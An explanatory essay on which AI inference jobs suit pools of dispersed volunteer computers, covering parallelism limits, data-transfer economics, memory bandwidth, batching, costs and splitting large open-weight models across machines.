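# Which AI workloads can be spread over dispersed computers, and which cannot

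## What allows a job to be spread over many machines

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The weights are numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. A typical example is Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2026 under a licence that lets anyone run, copy and alter it. In Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3.6-27B*, the company claims that the model has better coding scores than its previous open flagship, which has 397 billion parameters. Alibaba is describing its own product, but if the claim is even roughly right, people with modest hardware can now run models as capable as those that needed a data centre a year or two earlier.

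Since every copy of a model's weights is identical, people who own separate computers can each run the same model and divide a job among themselves. A dispersed pool is a set of computers with different owners in different places, connected only by the ordinary internet. It might consist of two thousand gaming PCs, whose graphics cards are good at the arithmetic that neural networks need, plus some university servers that are idle at night and a few machines in the offices of small firms. The connections between these machines are slower than those inside a data centre. No one controls the whole pool, and a machine may leave it whenever its owner wants to play a game.

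One reason to build such a pool is to check someone with far more computing power. A countervailing use of AI is one in which citizens, journalists, courts, opposition parties or smaller states check a more powerful actor. The phrase echoes "countervailing power", which the economist John Kenneth Galbraith coined in the 1950s for the ability of buyers, unions and others to hold large firms in check. For example, a group of newspapers that obtained two million pages of procurement records could have a model read every page for signs that a ministry steered contracts to one supplier. Several university departments could also get hold of the open-weight model behind a welfare agency's screening tool, feed it 50,000 invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the decisions.

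Both of these jobs suit a dispersed pool of computers, but many others do not. It is better to judge a job by how much its pieces depend on one another, how much data has to travel for each unit of computing, and when the result is due. The pool's total computing power is a poor guide to whether a job will suit it.

### Dependence

Computer scientists describe the structure of a job with two quantities. Work, W, is all the computation in the job. Span, D, is its longest chain of steps that must follow one another. If one measures both in minutes on a single machine, then the time T that n equal machines need obeys

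T ≥ max(W/n, D).

The W/n part holds because n machines can do at most n minutes of work per minute. The D part holds because adding machines cannot shorten a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

The finishing time also has an upper limit if the scheduler hands each task to a free machine as soon as the task is ready. *Scheduling Parallel Computations*, a set of Princeton University lecture notes, puts the time below W/n + D, where W is the total work, n is the number of machines and D is the length of the longest chain of dependent tasks. The notes illustrate the gap between the lower and upper limits with ten equal tasks whose longest chain is five tasks long. Two machines need at least five steps. A sensible order takes six, because one machine is idle in the first and last steps, and a careless order takes seven.

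Reading documents fits this scheme very well. If 10,000 documents take one minute each and merging the results takes another ten minutes, W is 10,010 minutes, or about a week, and D is 11 minutes (one document, then the merge). On 500 machines the job takes between 20 and 31 minutes. A chain of 10,010 one-minute steps, each of which starts from the result of the previous one, has the same W, but its D is also 10,010 minutes, so it takes about a week even on 500 machines.

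The ratio W/D is the largest speed-up that any number of machines can give, and it is easy to misjudge by eye. *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?* (2022), an introduction to the theory for programmers, has a diagram of 18 instructions with many branches running side by side. The longest chain has nine instructions, so the speed-up is at most a factor of two, though the author admits that it looks like more.

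People often meet the same idea in an older and cruder form. Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, argued in 1967 against building computers out of many processors. Gene Amdahl, who designed computers at IBM, observed that about 40% of the instructions in real programs went on "housekeeping", the moving and arranging of data. He thought that engineers might halve this share but would hardly cut it to a third, and since housekeeping seemed to be sequential, he put the most that parallel machines could gain at five to seven times. His paper contains no formula. Later writers supplied one, and it appears in course notes from the University of Washington among many other places. If a share s of the job must run serially and the rest divides perfectly, the speed-up S on n machines is

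S = 1/(s + (1 − s)/n).

As n grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards nothing and S approaches 1/s. A job with 5% serial steps, the example in a Saylor Academy course, therefore never runs more than 20 times faster. The approach to that limit is also slow, so most of a large pool goes to waste:

| Serial share of the job | 20 machines | 100 machines | 1,000 machines | 10,000 machines | Limit |
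|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 times | 17 times | 19.6 times | just under 20 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 17 times | 50 times | 91 times | 99 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 19.6 times | 91 times | 500 times | 909 times | 1,000 times |

Amdahl's law is a special case of the span bound. If a share s of the work must run serially, then the span D is at least s × W, so W/D can't exceed 1/s. The span bound is more useful because few real jobs divide neatly into one serial part and one parallel part.

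Read on its own, the table is too gloomy. It assumes that the job stays the same size while the pool grows, and Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that outside academic exercises this almost never happens. People who get a bigger computer give it a bigger problem. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, his group ran three physical simulations on 1,024 processors, with serial steps taking 0.4 to 0.8% of the running time. Amdahl's formula with those percentages gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson reports 1,016 to 1,021, counting speed-up as the time that one processor would have needed for the enlarged problem. His version is

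scaled speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′) × n,

where s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine.

The two formulas apply to different situations, and a dispersed pool will meet both. Gustafson's applies when the job grows with the pool. A newspaper that gets ten times as many volunteers, for example, can read ten times as many documents while the final merge grows only a little. But a lawyer who needs one long chain of reasoning by tomorrow morning has a job of fixed size, and ten times as many volunteers may not produce the answer any sooner. For some problems, mathematicians have proved, or strongly suspect, that no rearrangement will shorten the chain.

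### Traffic

Even when a job splits into independent pieces, each piece has to be sent to a machine and its result sent back. If that takes longer than the computing, the owner of the data would do better to run the job on one local computer.

The classic treatment is *Distributed Computing Economics* (2003) by Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft. Gray compared the cost of computing with the cost of sending data, using the prices of the day for a $2,000 computer with a 2 GHz processor and a long-distance line at $100 a month for one megabit per second. At these prices, one dollar bought either a gigabyte of traffic or about ten trillion processor instructions, some eight hours of computing. Dividing the instructions by the bytes gives his break-even point of 10,000 instructions per byte. Below that, sending a job's data costs more than running the job. He thought outsourcing became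 attractive at about 30,000 instructions per byte, but in his conclusion he asked for 100,000. He warned that all his figures were good only to within a factor of three.

Most everyday computing fails this test badly. Loading data into a database takes about 1,000 instructions per byte. The software that identified stars and galaxies in Sloan Digital Sky Survey images took about 10,000, which is the threshold for passing, while rendering *Toy Story 2* took 200,000 to 600,000.

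Gray's best case was SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio-telescope recordings for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations. In a typical job, a PC spent 12 hours processing half a megabyte of recordings. By early 2003 the project had sent out a billion jobs, at a network cost of about $1 million, and had received more than a million years of processor time, worth over $1 billion at his prices. Gray gives the ratio of computing cost to network cost as 10,000 to 1. His figures for a single job put it closer to 3,000 to 1, or about 3 × 10⁷ instructions per byte, but both ratios are far above the threshold.

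One of Gray's examples clears the threshold but still has to run in one place. Researchers at the Cornell Theory Center simulated how a crack spreads through a mechanical part. The job took about 100 megabytes of input, produced 10 gigabytes of output and ran for more than seven processor-years, so it performed over a million instructions for every byte in or out. But each machine in such a simulation holds one patch of the material, and the next state of a patch depends on its neighbours, so the machines must exchange data continually. The important measure is then the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machines can pass data to the other half. Gray estimated that network traffic inside a cluster of cheap computers cost 10,000 times less than traffic over the internet, and the crack simulation needed that cheaper traffic. A traffic count therefore has to include the data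 that machines exchange during the job, as well as the job's input and output.

The same sum for a language model starts from the token, the unit of text that such a model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. Qwen3.6-27B is a dense model, which means that all its parameters take part in processing every token. Each parameter costs roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a document of 10,000 tokens takes about

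2 × 27 × 10⁹ × 10,000 = 5.4 × 10¹⁴ operations.

The document is about 40 kilobytes of text, so the job takes 1.35 × 10¹⁰ operations per byte, over a million times Gray's break-even. Counting the operations that relate tokens to one another, which this estimate leaves out, would raise the figure. The answer, perhaps a paragraph, adds almost nothing to the traffic.

Each machine must also download the model's weights before it can process any documents. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 14 gigabytes, which some home machines can hold in memory. If the machine then processes only one document, the ratio falls to about 40,000 operations per byte transferred. If it processes 1,000, the download adds 14 megabytes per document and the ratio is about 4 × 10⁷, close to that of SETI@home.

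| Job | Instructions or operations per byte sent |
|---|---|
| Loading a database | 1,000 |
| Finding stars in sky-survey images | 10,000 |
| Rendering *Toy Story 2* | 200,000 to 600,000 |
| Simulating crack propagation | over 1,000,000, but with constant traffic between machines |
| SETI@home | about 3 × 10⁷ |
| 27-billion-parameter model, 1,000 documents, weights included | about 4 × 10⁷ |
| The same model, weights already in place | about 1.35 × 10¹⁰ |

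These comparisons make the language model look better than it should, because they set modern operations against prices from 2003. Gray wrote that his analysis would fail if telecom prices fell faster than Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (Boudreau, 2026) puts the lowest price for internet transit, the wholesale carriage of data between networks, at $0.03 a month per megabit per second in the second quarter of 2026. Gray's price was $100, so the price has fallen by a factor of more than 3,000 since then.

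The price of arithmetic has fallen even further. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the one-year rental price of an H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor, at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If it manages 40% of that in practice, a dollar buys about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 60,000 times what Gray's dollar bought. (Each of these operations is simpler than one of his processor instructions, but multiplications and additions are what a language model needs.) Communication has therefore become more expensive relative to computing, which has raised the break-even point to about 200,000 operations per byte at wholesale transit prices, with the lines as busy as Gray assumed. The language model performs well over that many operations per byte, even when its weights are counted in the data sent.

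The result is closer at the prices a small organisation would pay a cloud company. Security Boulevard's *AWS Data Transfer Costs* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service charges about $0.09 for each gigabyte sent out to the internet and nothing for data coming in. That moves the break-even to about 5.5 × 10⁷ operations per byte. Sending a document alone still clears it by a factor of about 250. But sending the weights to one machine costs $1.26, while the H100 time for reading 1,000 documents costs about $0.88, so the download costs more than the computing if the machine leaves the pool after 1,000 documents. The two costs are equal at around 1,400 documents, and the computing reaches Gray's comfortable three-to-one ratio at about 4,300. A card a tenth as fast as the H100 would take about 16 hours to read 4,300 documents.

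The rental figure is also inexact. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median posted price of $1.60 an hour for the group of processors that includes the H100, which would make computing cheaper and raise the break-even by about half. Using the price of a hosted service instead would lower it. *Qwen3.6 27B* (2026), a listing of hosted models, gives a price for this model of about $0.29 per million tokens read, or $2.89 for the thousand documents, which is more than twice the cost of the download. Gray's conclusion therefore still holds with updated prices, provided the machines keep the weights for more than a short time.

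Gray had earlier described the same condition in biology. Programs that match a DNA or protein sequence against a reference database need a lot of computation, but they also need nearby access to the whole database, about 40 gigabytes in his example. He thought sending the database to a distant machine was worthwhile only for a search that took thousands of hours, and he recommended running ordinary searches on machines that already held the data. In the version later reprinted in ACM Queue, he added that computing set up in advance is likely to be cheaper for most applications. A volunteer who keeps a model on disk from one project to the next has set up a machine in advance in this way.

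The organiser of a pool will rarely pay Amazon's rate to send out the weights, since popular open models are free to download from public repositories and most home connections cost the same however much data they carry. At the tiered prices Security Boulevard lists, sending the file from Amazon's cloud to 10,000 machines within a month would cost about $10,600, which a newspaper consortium could afford but a local campaign group might not.

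### Latency, throughput and deadlines

The speed of a computer system can mean its latency, which is the time one request takes from start to finish, or its throughput, which is the output it produces per second across all requests. The two tend to improve together on a single machine, but in a dispersed pool one can improve without the other.

If 1,000 home machines each generate 20 tokens per second, their joint throughput is 20,000 tokens per second. But a person who requests a 2,000-token answer still waits 100 seconds, because one machine generates the whole answer and the other 999 can't speed it up. Adding another 1,000 machines would double the pool's throughput but leave the wait unchanged. A single data-centre machine that generates 200 tokens per second for one user delivers the same answer in ten seconds, though its total throughput may be a small fraction of the pool's.

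Whether this matters depends on the deadline. The ceiling W/n + D gives a rough rule: to finish within a time L, a pool needs at most

n = W/(L − D)

equal machines, provided that L is longer than D. The 10,000 documents from before have a W of 10,010 minutes and a D of 11. For a deadline of one hour, 205 machines are enough. For a deadline of ten minutes, no number of them is, since reading the last document and merging the results already takes eleven. The only remedy there is a faster machine or a different method, and the fastest machines are in the data centres of the companies and governments that the pool might want to check.

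The formula also assumes that all machines are equally fast and always on. Home machines differ in speed and are sometimes off, and the job isn't finished until the last necessary result arrives. A prudent organiser therefore recruits more machines than the number calculated with the formula and allows extra time before the deadline.

Delay is not a serious problem for many countervailing uses. Investigative journalists may spend months on an archive, so it makes little difference to them whether a page takes two seconds or two minutes. Speed matters more to a party that wants to check a minister's figures during a televised debate, or to an election monitor who must decide within the hour whether to challenge a count. The computation may be tiny, but a pool tuned for throughput could still deliver the result too late.

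### The record of volunteer computing

Volunteers have pooled dispersed computers since the 1990s. Gray called SETI@home the most powerful computer in the world, at 54 trillion operations per second in January 2003. On a single day that February, volunteers gave it 1,300 years of processor time. In return, they got a screen saver, a part in the search for alien life and a league table of teams.

The project's developers at the University of California, Berkeley, went on to write BOINC, a general program that lets volunteers give spare computing time to many different projects. One of these projects, Einstein@Home, searches telescope data for pulsars and has found dozens of them. Climateprediction.net shows how a job with a long serial chain can still suit a pool. In a climate simulation, each simulated day starts from the day before, so nobody can divide a single run among distant machines.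 The project gives each volunteer a complete run with slightly different settings, which is slow but doesn't depend on any other run, and then compares the thousands of results.

Folding@home, which began at Stanford University in 2000, uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. In the spring of 2020, when many new volunteers joined to study the proteins of the coronavirus, its combined speed passed 10¹⁸ operations per second, which no supercomputer on the public rankings had then reached. A single long simulation is hard to divide among these computers because it advances in steps of a few millionths of a billionth of a second, each computed from the last. Folding@home instead runs many short simulations that start from different shapes of the protein, then combines them into a statistical model of how often the protein passes from one shape to another.

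Within each Folding@home simulation, the server can still issue the next stretch only after a volunteer has returned the previous one. The project therefore sets a deadline for every piece of work, gives bonus points for returning it early, and sends it to another volunteer if the deadline passes.

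## What one contributor's machine can run

In all these volunteer projects, a machine takes a complete piece of work, finishes it alone and returns the result. A machine can run a language model the same way if the whole model fits on it. It keeps the weights on its disk, takes documents or questions from a queue, and processes them without exchanging data with other machines.

Companies also run models this way inside data centres. Red Hat, which sells software for the purpose, says that throughput grows in proportion to the number of complete copies. But every machine has to hold all the weights, which leaves less memory for requests, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (Topcu, Cim and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends whole copies for high-throughput jobs without strict time limits, provided that the model fits with memory to spare. Several machines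 can also hold a larger model between them, but then they have to communicate for every token.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model writes one token at a time. It processes the text so far, produces a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Without a shortcut, it would have to process the whole text again for each new token. *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), by Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for dispersed AI computing, explains how programs avoid this repetition. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to find which tokens matter, then mixes in their values. The earlier keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the program keeps them in memory, in a store called the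 KV cache.

Inference therefore has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, fills the cache and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it makes one pass for each further token, processing only the newest token and reading the stored results for earlier ones from the cache.

Different parts of the hardware limit the speed of prefill and decode. On every pass, the processor has to fetch the weights from memory. During prefill with a 10,000-token prompt, it uses each weight 10,000 times per fetch, so its arithmetic speed is the limit. During decode, it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, then has to wait for the next weight. Prime Intellect calculates that an H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte. Decoding one answer with 16-bit weights uses only about one operation per byte,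 so the arithmetic units are idle almost the whole time.

### The memory-bandwidth limit

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can read its own memory. It puts a ceiling on the speed of a single conversation:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights.

Active weights are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in a dense model means all of them. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* gives a stricter version that adds the KV cache to the byte count, because the processor has to read the cache at every step too.

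Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. The model in that test, which Alibaba released in August 2026, takes up about 17 GB at four bits. (Four bits for every parameter would come to 13.5 GB, but such files usually keep some parameters at higher precision.) The ceiling is then

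1,800 / 17 ≈ 106 tokens per second,

or about 80 words per second, far faster than anyone reads.

Real machines fall short of this ceiling, and those with the fastest memory fall furthest short. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia data-centre cards. With a short context, one of the models reached 81% of the ceiling on an L4 (300 gigabytes per second of bandwidth) but only 27% on an H100 (3,350). Chen traced part of the gap to the computer's main processor, which has to launch each of the many small operations in a pass. Faster memory doesn't shorten that work. On the A100, whose bandwidth is the closest of the four to the RTX 5090's, the figure was 31%. A volunteer with untuned software might therefore get only a third of the 106 tokens.

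The speed gained from compression also depends on the software. On the L4, compressing the model from 16 bits to four should have made it nearly four times as fast. Chen found that one program cut the time per token only from 62 to 59 milliseconds, another cut it to 45, and the best cut it to 17. An organiser who wants predictable speeds should tell volunteers which software to install as well as which model.

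Heavier compression makes a model faster but somewhat less accurate. *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field* (Bartlett, 2026) compares a 7.2 GB version of Qwen3.8 27B with the four-bit version. The 7.2 GB version generates text 1.8 times as fast on an older gaming card, but it got 12 of 47 cases right in Bartlett's routing test, while the four-bit version got 19.

A computer can also generate tokens faster by reading fewer weights for each one. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into small groups, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. Qwen3.6 35B A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 36 billion parameters per token. All the experts must still be quickly accessible, but they don't all have to be on the graphics card. Hackaday's *AI On Your Gaming PC* (2026) describes Strata, a program that runs a 125-billion-parameter model on a card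 with 12 GB of memory. It keeps the most-used experts on the card, the full set in the computer's main memory and a large lookup table on disk. Its developer claims 50 to 90 tokens per second. Strata also has the model predict several tokens ahead and check them in a single pass, so reading the weights once can yield more than one token.

### Batching

A single conversation leaves most of a card's arithmetic unused, and other requests can fill the gap. In batching, the processor fetches each weight once and applies it to the newest token of every request in the batch. If W is the size of the weights, K the size of each request's cache and BW the bandwidth, one step for B requests takes at least

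(W + B × K) / BW

seconds and produces B tokens. This holds until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, which on an H100 with 16-bit weights happens at a batch of about 295. A home card normally runs out of memory long before that. Prime Intellect gives the largest batch that fits as

B_max = (M − W − C) / (c × k), rounded down,

where M is the card's memory, C is a reserve for intermediate results, c is the number of tokens in each request and k is the size of the cache per token.

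The last quantity varies a lot between models. It is 0.82 MB for Llama 2 13B, from 2023, but only about 0.13 MB for Mistral 7B, where groups of attention units share their keys and values. *FlashAccel* (2026) uses an example with 2 GB for a request of 8,000 tokens, or 0.25 MB per token. If Qwen3.8 27B needs the same and the reserve is 2 GB, an RTX 5090 has 13 GB left for caches, enough for 52,000 tokens. It could hold 26 requests of 2,000 tokens or six of 8,000. The step formula then gives these ceilings:

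| Requests at once | Tokens in each | Speed of each request | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 103 tokens/s | 103 tokens/s |
| 8 | 2,000 | 86 tokens/s | 686 tokens/s |
| 26 | 2,000 | 60 tokens/s | 1,560 tokens/s |
| 1 | 8,000 | 95 tokens/s | 95 tokens/s |
| 6 | 8,000 | 62 tokens/s | 372 tokens/s |

When a machine processes many short requests at once, its total output rises fifteenfold, while each request slows by about 40%. An organiser with a thousand short documents to process should therefore send each volunteer a few dozen at a time. A person chatting with the model can't use this extra capacity, because they need each answer before asking the next question.

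Long requests gain less from batching because each request needs its own cache, even though they all share the model's weights. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and long contexts, *HiKV* (2026) puts the cache's share of memory traffic at around 20% with one request and over 90% with 64. With 64 requests, enlarging the batch mostly adds more cache to read. Storing the cache at eight bits instead of 16 halves its size. Knoop and Holtmann cite tests in which this preserved more than 99% of accuracy (*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

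### Which models fit on which machines

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 how large a model a gaming card can hold at four-bit precision. It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, 2 GB for overheads and 6.6 GB for the cache of one 8,000-token request. The limit was about 27 billion parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. Long chains of reasoning lower the limit because they need more cache. Epoch estimates that a 20,000-token answer would need 15 GB, reducing the limit on the RTX 5090 to about 25 billion parameters, though models that need less cache could be larger.

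Artificial Analysis ranks Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B highest in its *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. Its *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* covers models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, for workstations and expensive laptops. The largest open models need servers. Red Hat suggests using 16 H100 GPUs to run Qwen3.5-397B at eight bits.

| Machine | Examples from 2026 | Parameters | Weights at four bits |
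|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC with a 32 GB card | Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Nanbeige4.3-33B | 27 to 33 billion | 15 to 18 GB |
| Workstation or laptop with 64 to 128 GB | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 billion | 40 GB |
| Server | Qwen3.5-397B, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 | 397 billion to 2.8 trillion | 210 GB to 1.5 TB |

Size is a poor guide to ability, however. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the model, with 27 billion parameters, scored within a point of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion.

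The gap to the best closed models is wider. Epoch AI found that models able to run on one gaming card trailed the frontier by 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index and by 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote on answers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, has no newer figure for home hardware. For open models of any size, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

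These figures probably understate how far home machines lag. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that also holds for models that run on gaming cards, the real lag is between one and two years.

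How much this matters depends on the job. In *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, Lasn (2026) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop, and each extracted at least 39 of 40 data fields correctly. The smallest, the only one he tried on text-matching patterns, got at most three of six right. A newspaper extracting names and sums from invoices can manage with one of these models, but a campaign group looking for a subtle flaw in a company's technical defence may need a better one.

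### Cost, and the risk of refusal

A data centre can process larger batches than a home machine. An H100 with 80 GB would have room for 122 of the 2,000-token requests and, by the same formula, could generate about 5,200 tokens per second, over three times as many as the gaming card. Providers also give discounts to customers who can wait. OpenAI introduced half-price batch processing in April 2024 for jobs returned within 24 hours, and Anthropic followed that October. Jobs that can wait a day are also the ones that suit a dispersed pool, so a pool has to compete with these discounted prices.

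The estimated costs don't support this for small models. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts. At the ceiling of 1,560 tokens per second, it would generate a million tokens in 11 minutes and use about 1.2 cents of electricity at the American price of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour. An H100 at $2.35 an hour would cost about 12 cents for the same output, and Artificial Analysis lists a price of $0.47 for Qwen3.8 27B from commercial hosts. Even if the home card ran at half that speed and the organiser sent out every task twice to catch errors, the electricity would cost only about 5 cents.

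Knoop and Holtmann reached a similar result from tests on gaming cards. They put electricity at $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens, which is 40 to 200 times cheaper than budget cloud services. Including the price of the hardware, spread over two years, the total is $0.02 to $0.09. They claim that a card pays for itself in under four months, but this assumes 30 million tokens a day, more than most volunteers would process in their idle hours. Volunteers who bought their cards for games need to count only the electricity.

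The objection is stronger when a home machine serves one conversation at a time. A million tokens then take 2.7 hours and cost about 19 cents in the United States, or 62 cents at the German price of about $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, which is more than the commercial hosts charge. The largest models don't fit on a home machine, so the price comparison doesn't apply to them.

The other argument for a pool is that no single provider can shut it down. A company that sells access to a closed model can refuse a customer, close an account or withdraw the model, but it can't remove weights from a volunteer's disk. However, a group can also avoid depending on one company by renting open-weight models. About ten companies host Qwen3.8 27B, so a newspaper turned away by one could move to another within a day. It could also rent bare hardware, as Knoop and Holtmann did for their tests through VAST.ai, a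 marketplace where owners rent out their graphics cards. Renting also gives access to models that only servers can run. For a group with some money that fears refusal by one company, renting from several is simpler than recruiting hundreds of volunteers.

A pool is more useful when all the hosts come under pressure at once, for instance if a government orders every hosting company in the country to drop a customer, or if payment companies stop serving that customer. It also suits groups that have many supporters but little money. Auditors have another reason to keep their own copies of the weights, since they may need to repeat a test on exactly the same model a year later. A host may have retired the model by then, and *How far behind are open models?* notes that faults in hosts' software sometimes subtly degrade the open models they serve.

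Even a pool depends on developers continuing to publish weights. If developers stopped, volunteers could keep using the models they already had, but those models would fall further behind the frontier every month.

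## Splitting one model over several machines

The largest open-weight models take up 210 GB to 1.5 TB even at four bits per parameter, so running one would need eight to about fifty 32 GB gaming cards. A pool can run such a model if each member holds part of it.

### Pipeline parallelism

A language model is a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer receives a list of numbers for the current token, called its hidden state, changes it and passes it on. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. A pool writes one token like this:

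1. The user's computer converts the newest token into a hidden state and sends it to the first machine.
2. The first machine runs its layers, stores the new keys and values in its own part of the KV cache, and sends the result to the second machine.
3. Each further machine does the same with its own layers.
4. The user's computer receives the final state, works out the probabilities for the next token and picks one.
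5. The new token goes to the first machine, and the round starts again.

Little data passes between the machines, because the weights and the cache stay where they are. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of one token's state as 24 KB for a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. A 100 Mbit/s line sends that in 2 milliseconds.

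The stages of one request can't overlap, however. The first machine has to wait for the last one to finish before it can start on the next token, so only one machine works at a time. Splitting the model provides enough memory to hold it, but each token still has to go through the same steps in sequence.

### The time each token takes

The time per token is the sum over all stages:

time per token = (c₁ + t₁) + (c₂ + t₂) + … + (cₙ + tₙ),

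where c is a machine's computing time and t is the time its result takes to reach the next machine (or, for the last machine, to get back to the start). Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, break the transfer time down further:

t = λ + B × d / S.

Here λ is the delay of the link, B is the number of requests travelling together, d is the size of one request's state and S is the bandwidth.

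Suppose that eight machines compute for 10 ms each and that every hop takes 50 ms. This is a little less than the 58 ms that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DeServe*, report between Google data centres on opposite sides of the United States. Each token then takes

8 × (10 + 50) = 480 ms,

and an answer of 20,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a model that reasons at length, takes about 2.7 hours. Meta's target for interactive services is under 25 ms per token, which would deliver the same answer in just over eight minutes. A single 50 ms hop already takes twice that long.

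Faster graphics cards would hardly help, because five sixths of the time is spent sending data between machines. Cards ten times as fast would cut the time per token only from 480 to 408 ms. Using fewer machines would help more, since four machines with more memory could do the same computing in 280 ms per token.

Batching raises the total output of a split model too. Wu and colleagues measured a decoding step at 66.6 ms for one request and 76.5 ms for 32, an increase of only 15%. With a batch of 32, each machine in the example would compute for 11.5 ms, but each hop would carry 32 times as much data. In Llama 3 70B, the model they used, a token's state has 8,192 numbers and takes 16 KB, so a batch of 32 sends half a megabyte per hop. Chen and colleagues put typical home connections at 20 to 500 Mbit/s.

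| Requests and line speed | Time per token | Total output | 20,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request, 100 Mbit/s | 0.48 s | 2 tokens/s | 2.7 hours |
| 32 requests, 1 Gbit/s | 0.53 s | 61 tokens/s | 2.9 hours |
| 32 requests, 100 Mbit/s | 0.83 s | 39 tokens/s | 4.6 hours |
| 32 requests, 20 Mbit/s | 2.2 s | 15 tokens/s | 12 hours |

On a fast connection, the batch produces almost 30 times as much output as one request, and each request takes about as long as it did alone. Sending the batch over a slow connection delays every request in it.

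Even with 32 requests, each machine computes for 11.5 ms and then waits half a second or more. A pool can fill that time by sending out more batches while the first is travelling, but every batch needs its own KV cache, and the graphics card soon runs out of memory. DeServe, which Wu and colleagues built at the University of California, Berkeley, moves the caches of waiting batches into the computer's main memory and returns each one just before its turn. They compared it with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. When they moved the machines from one data centre to opposite sides of the country, the throughput of vLLM's pipeline fell from 89 to 37 tokens per second, while DeServe's fell only from 445 to 434. With a simulated delay of 256 ms, DeServe still produced 443 tokens per second.

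Part of this lead is unrelated to distance. Without the extra batches and the cache swapping, their program produced 138 tokens per second across the country, so those techniques roughly tripled its throughput. The tests also used data-centre connections. A home line that uploads at 100 Mbit/s can carry at most about 760 of Llama's hidden states per second, however many batches are waiting.

### Splitting inside a layer

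Tensor parallelism gives every machine a slice of each layer. All the machines work on the same token at once, which can make a single answer faster inside a data centre. But they have to combine their partial results in every layer before starting the next. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so even one 50 ms exchange per layer would add four seconds to each token, ten times the travel time in the eight-machine pipeline.

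In Wu and colleagues' tests, tensor parallelism produced 253 tokens per second within one data centre, nearly three times as many as vLLM's pipeline. When they tried it across two regions, vLLM stopped with an error. They thought the delay or a lack of bandwidth might be the cause. Chen and colleagues use tensor parallelism only between cards in the same machine. This would also suit a volunteer who owns two cards.

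A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token, but splitting the experts over several machines still requires frequent communication. In expert parallelism, each machine holds some of the experts in every layer. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes three steps. The machines send each token to those that hold its experts, run the experts, and return the results to the machine that the token came from. Any machine may have to send data to any other, and these exchanges happen twice in every layer that has experts. With 60 such layers and 50 ms per exchange, the exchanges alone would take six seconds per token.

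All the experts must finish before the batch can enter the next layer, so the slowest machine determines how long each layer takes. *GEM* (2026), a paper on assigning experts to processors, treats this as a serious problem even inside a data centre. In a volunteer pool, a machine might be the slowest because its graphics card is old or, even with a new card, because its owner is uploading a video.

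*Accelerating Edge Inference for Distributed MoE Models with Latency-Optimized Expert Placement* (2025) argues that the data-centre method doesn't suit scattered servers with uneven memory, speed and connections. It proposes placing experts so that as many requests as possible stay on the local machine. This reduces traffic, but a token still has to wait whenever one of its experts is elsewhere. *Multi-Turn Distributed Inference with Mixture of Experts for 6G Edge--Cloud Networks* (2026) spreads the experts over six sites, but emulates all six on one server, with links of 10 to 80 Gbit/s and delays of 2 to 20 ms. The slowest of those links has a hundred times the bandwidth of a 100 Mbit/s home line, so the test is weak evidence of how a volunteer pool would perform.

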